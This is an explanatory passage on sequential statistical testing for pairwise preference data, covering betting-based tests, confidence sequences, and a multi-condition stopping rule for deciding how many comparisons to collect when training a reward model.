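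Sequential methods keep the total error rate below a set limit however often we check the results. Khosravi and Huo use one that works like a series of bets. To test whether people prefer A to B, we start with a wealth of 1 and bet a fixed fraction λ of our current wealth on A before each comparison. If A wins, we multiply the wealth by 1 + λ, and if B wins, we multiply it by 1 − λ. If people prefer A at most half the time, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, we can check after every comparison and declare A better when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of error.

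If 60% of people prefer A, the best fraction to bet is 0.2, and the wealth takes about 150 comparisons to reach 20. Nobody knows the best fraction in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average over five fractions from 0.03 to 0.5, which raises the number of comparisons to about 210. A single test planned in advance, with the same error limit and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, also needs about 150 comparisons.

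We can adjust the same bet to end a comparison when A and B are nearly equal. Suppose we would accept A as long as it is no more than 0.2 units worse than B, which means that at least 45% of people prefer A. We then bet that A wins more than 45% of comparisons, multiplying the wealth by 1 + 1.22λ when A wins and by 1 − λ when B wins. If A and B are exactly equal, the wealth reaches 20 after about 600 comparisons, and we can stop without knowing which is better. If we run such a bet against every possible win rate and keep the rates for which the wealth has never reached 20, we get a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often we check the results.

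Ranking many items needs a higher threshold because there are more chances of error. Khosravi and Huo describe a method by Gu and colleagues that uses pairwise votes and divides α by the number of ordered pairs. Twenty responses form 380 ordered pairs, so the wealth must reach 7,600 instead of 20, which takes about three times as many comparisons per pair. Khosravi and Huo's own method is for models scored on the same test items, such as several reward models on one set of prompts.

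### A stopping rule with thresholds

Each check requires retraining the reward model, so it is simpler to plan a few checks and divide the permitted error among them. Suppose the model will choose the best of 16 responses. We plan checks at 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and set aside 1,000 new prompts with 16 fixed responses each. A trusted judge rates the chosen responses in standard deviations of quality, with a random response at 0. We decide in advance that a gain of less than 0.07 is too small to justify doubling the number of comparisons again.

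At each look we train five models with different seeds on all the data and average the ratings of their choices. We stop only if all five conditions hold:

1. The upper confidence limit on the gain from the last doubling is below 0.07.
2. When we resample annotators and refit the last layer, test pairs with a fitted gap of at least 1 keep their order in 95% of resamples.
3. Over ten splits into halves, the average rank correlation within prompts is at least 0.8.
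4. The average ratings of the five models' choices, and of those from a model with a different base, all lie within 0.07 of each other.
5. In a sample of 100 test pairs with a fitted gap of at least 1, removing the most influential 0.1% of comparisons for each pair reverses no more than five.

The first condition uses an upper limit on the gain because a small test set can miss a real gain. The four looks give three doublings to test, so each test gets a third of the 5% error rate, which puts the upper limit 2.13 standard errors above the measured gain. If two models choose different responses for 40% of prompts, and the rating differences on those prompts have a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.02 and an upper limit about 0.04 above the measured gain.

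| Comparisons | Average rating | Gain from doubling | Upper limit | First condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.10 | | | |
| 20,000 | 1.24 | 0.14 | 0.18 | Fails |
| 40,000 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Fails |
| 80,000 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Holds |

In this example, we stop at 80,000 comparisons if the other conditions also hold. With only 250 test prompts, the margin would be 0.085, so the first condition would fail even if the measured gain were zero.

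The 5% limit applies only to the first condition. The other thresholds are rules of thumb, but adding them can't increase the chance of stopping too early. They also help to decide what to do next if the first condition holds but another fails. If the second or third fails, the obvious remedy is to add annotators. If only the fourth fails, collecting another 80,000 comparisons of the same kind may change little, and it is probably better to add new kinds of pairs or average several models.
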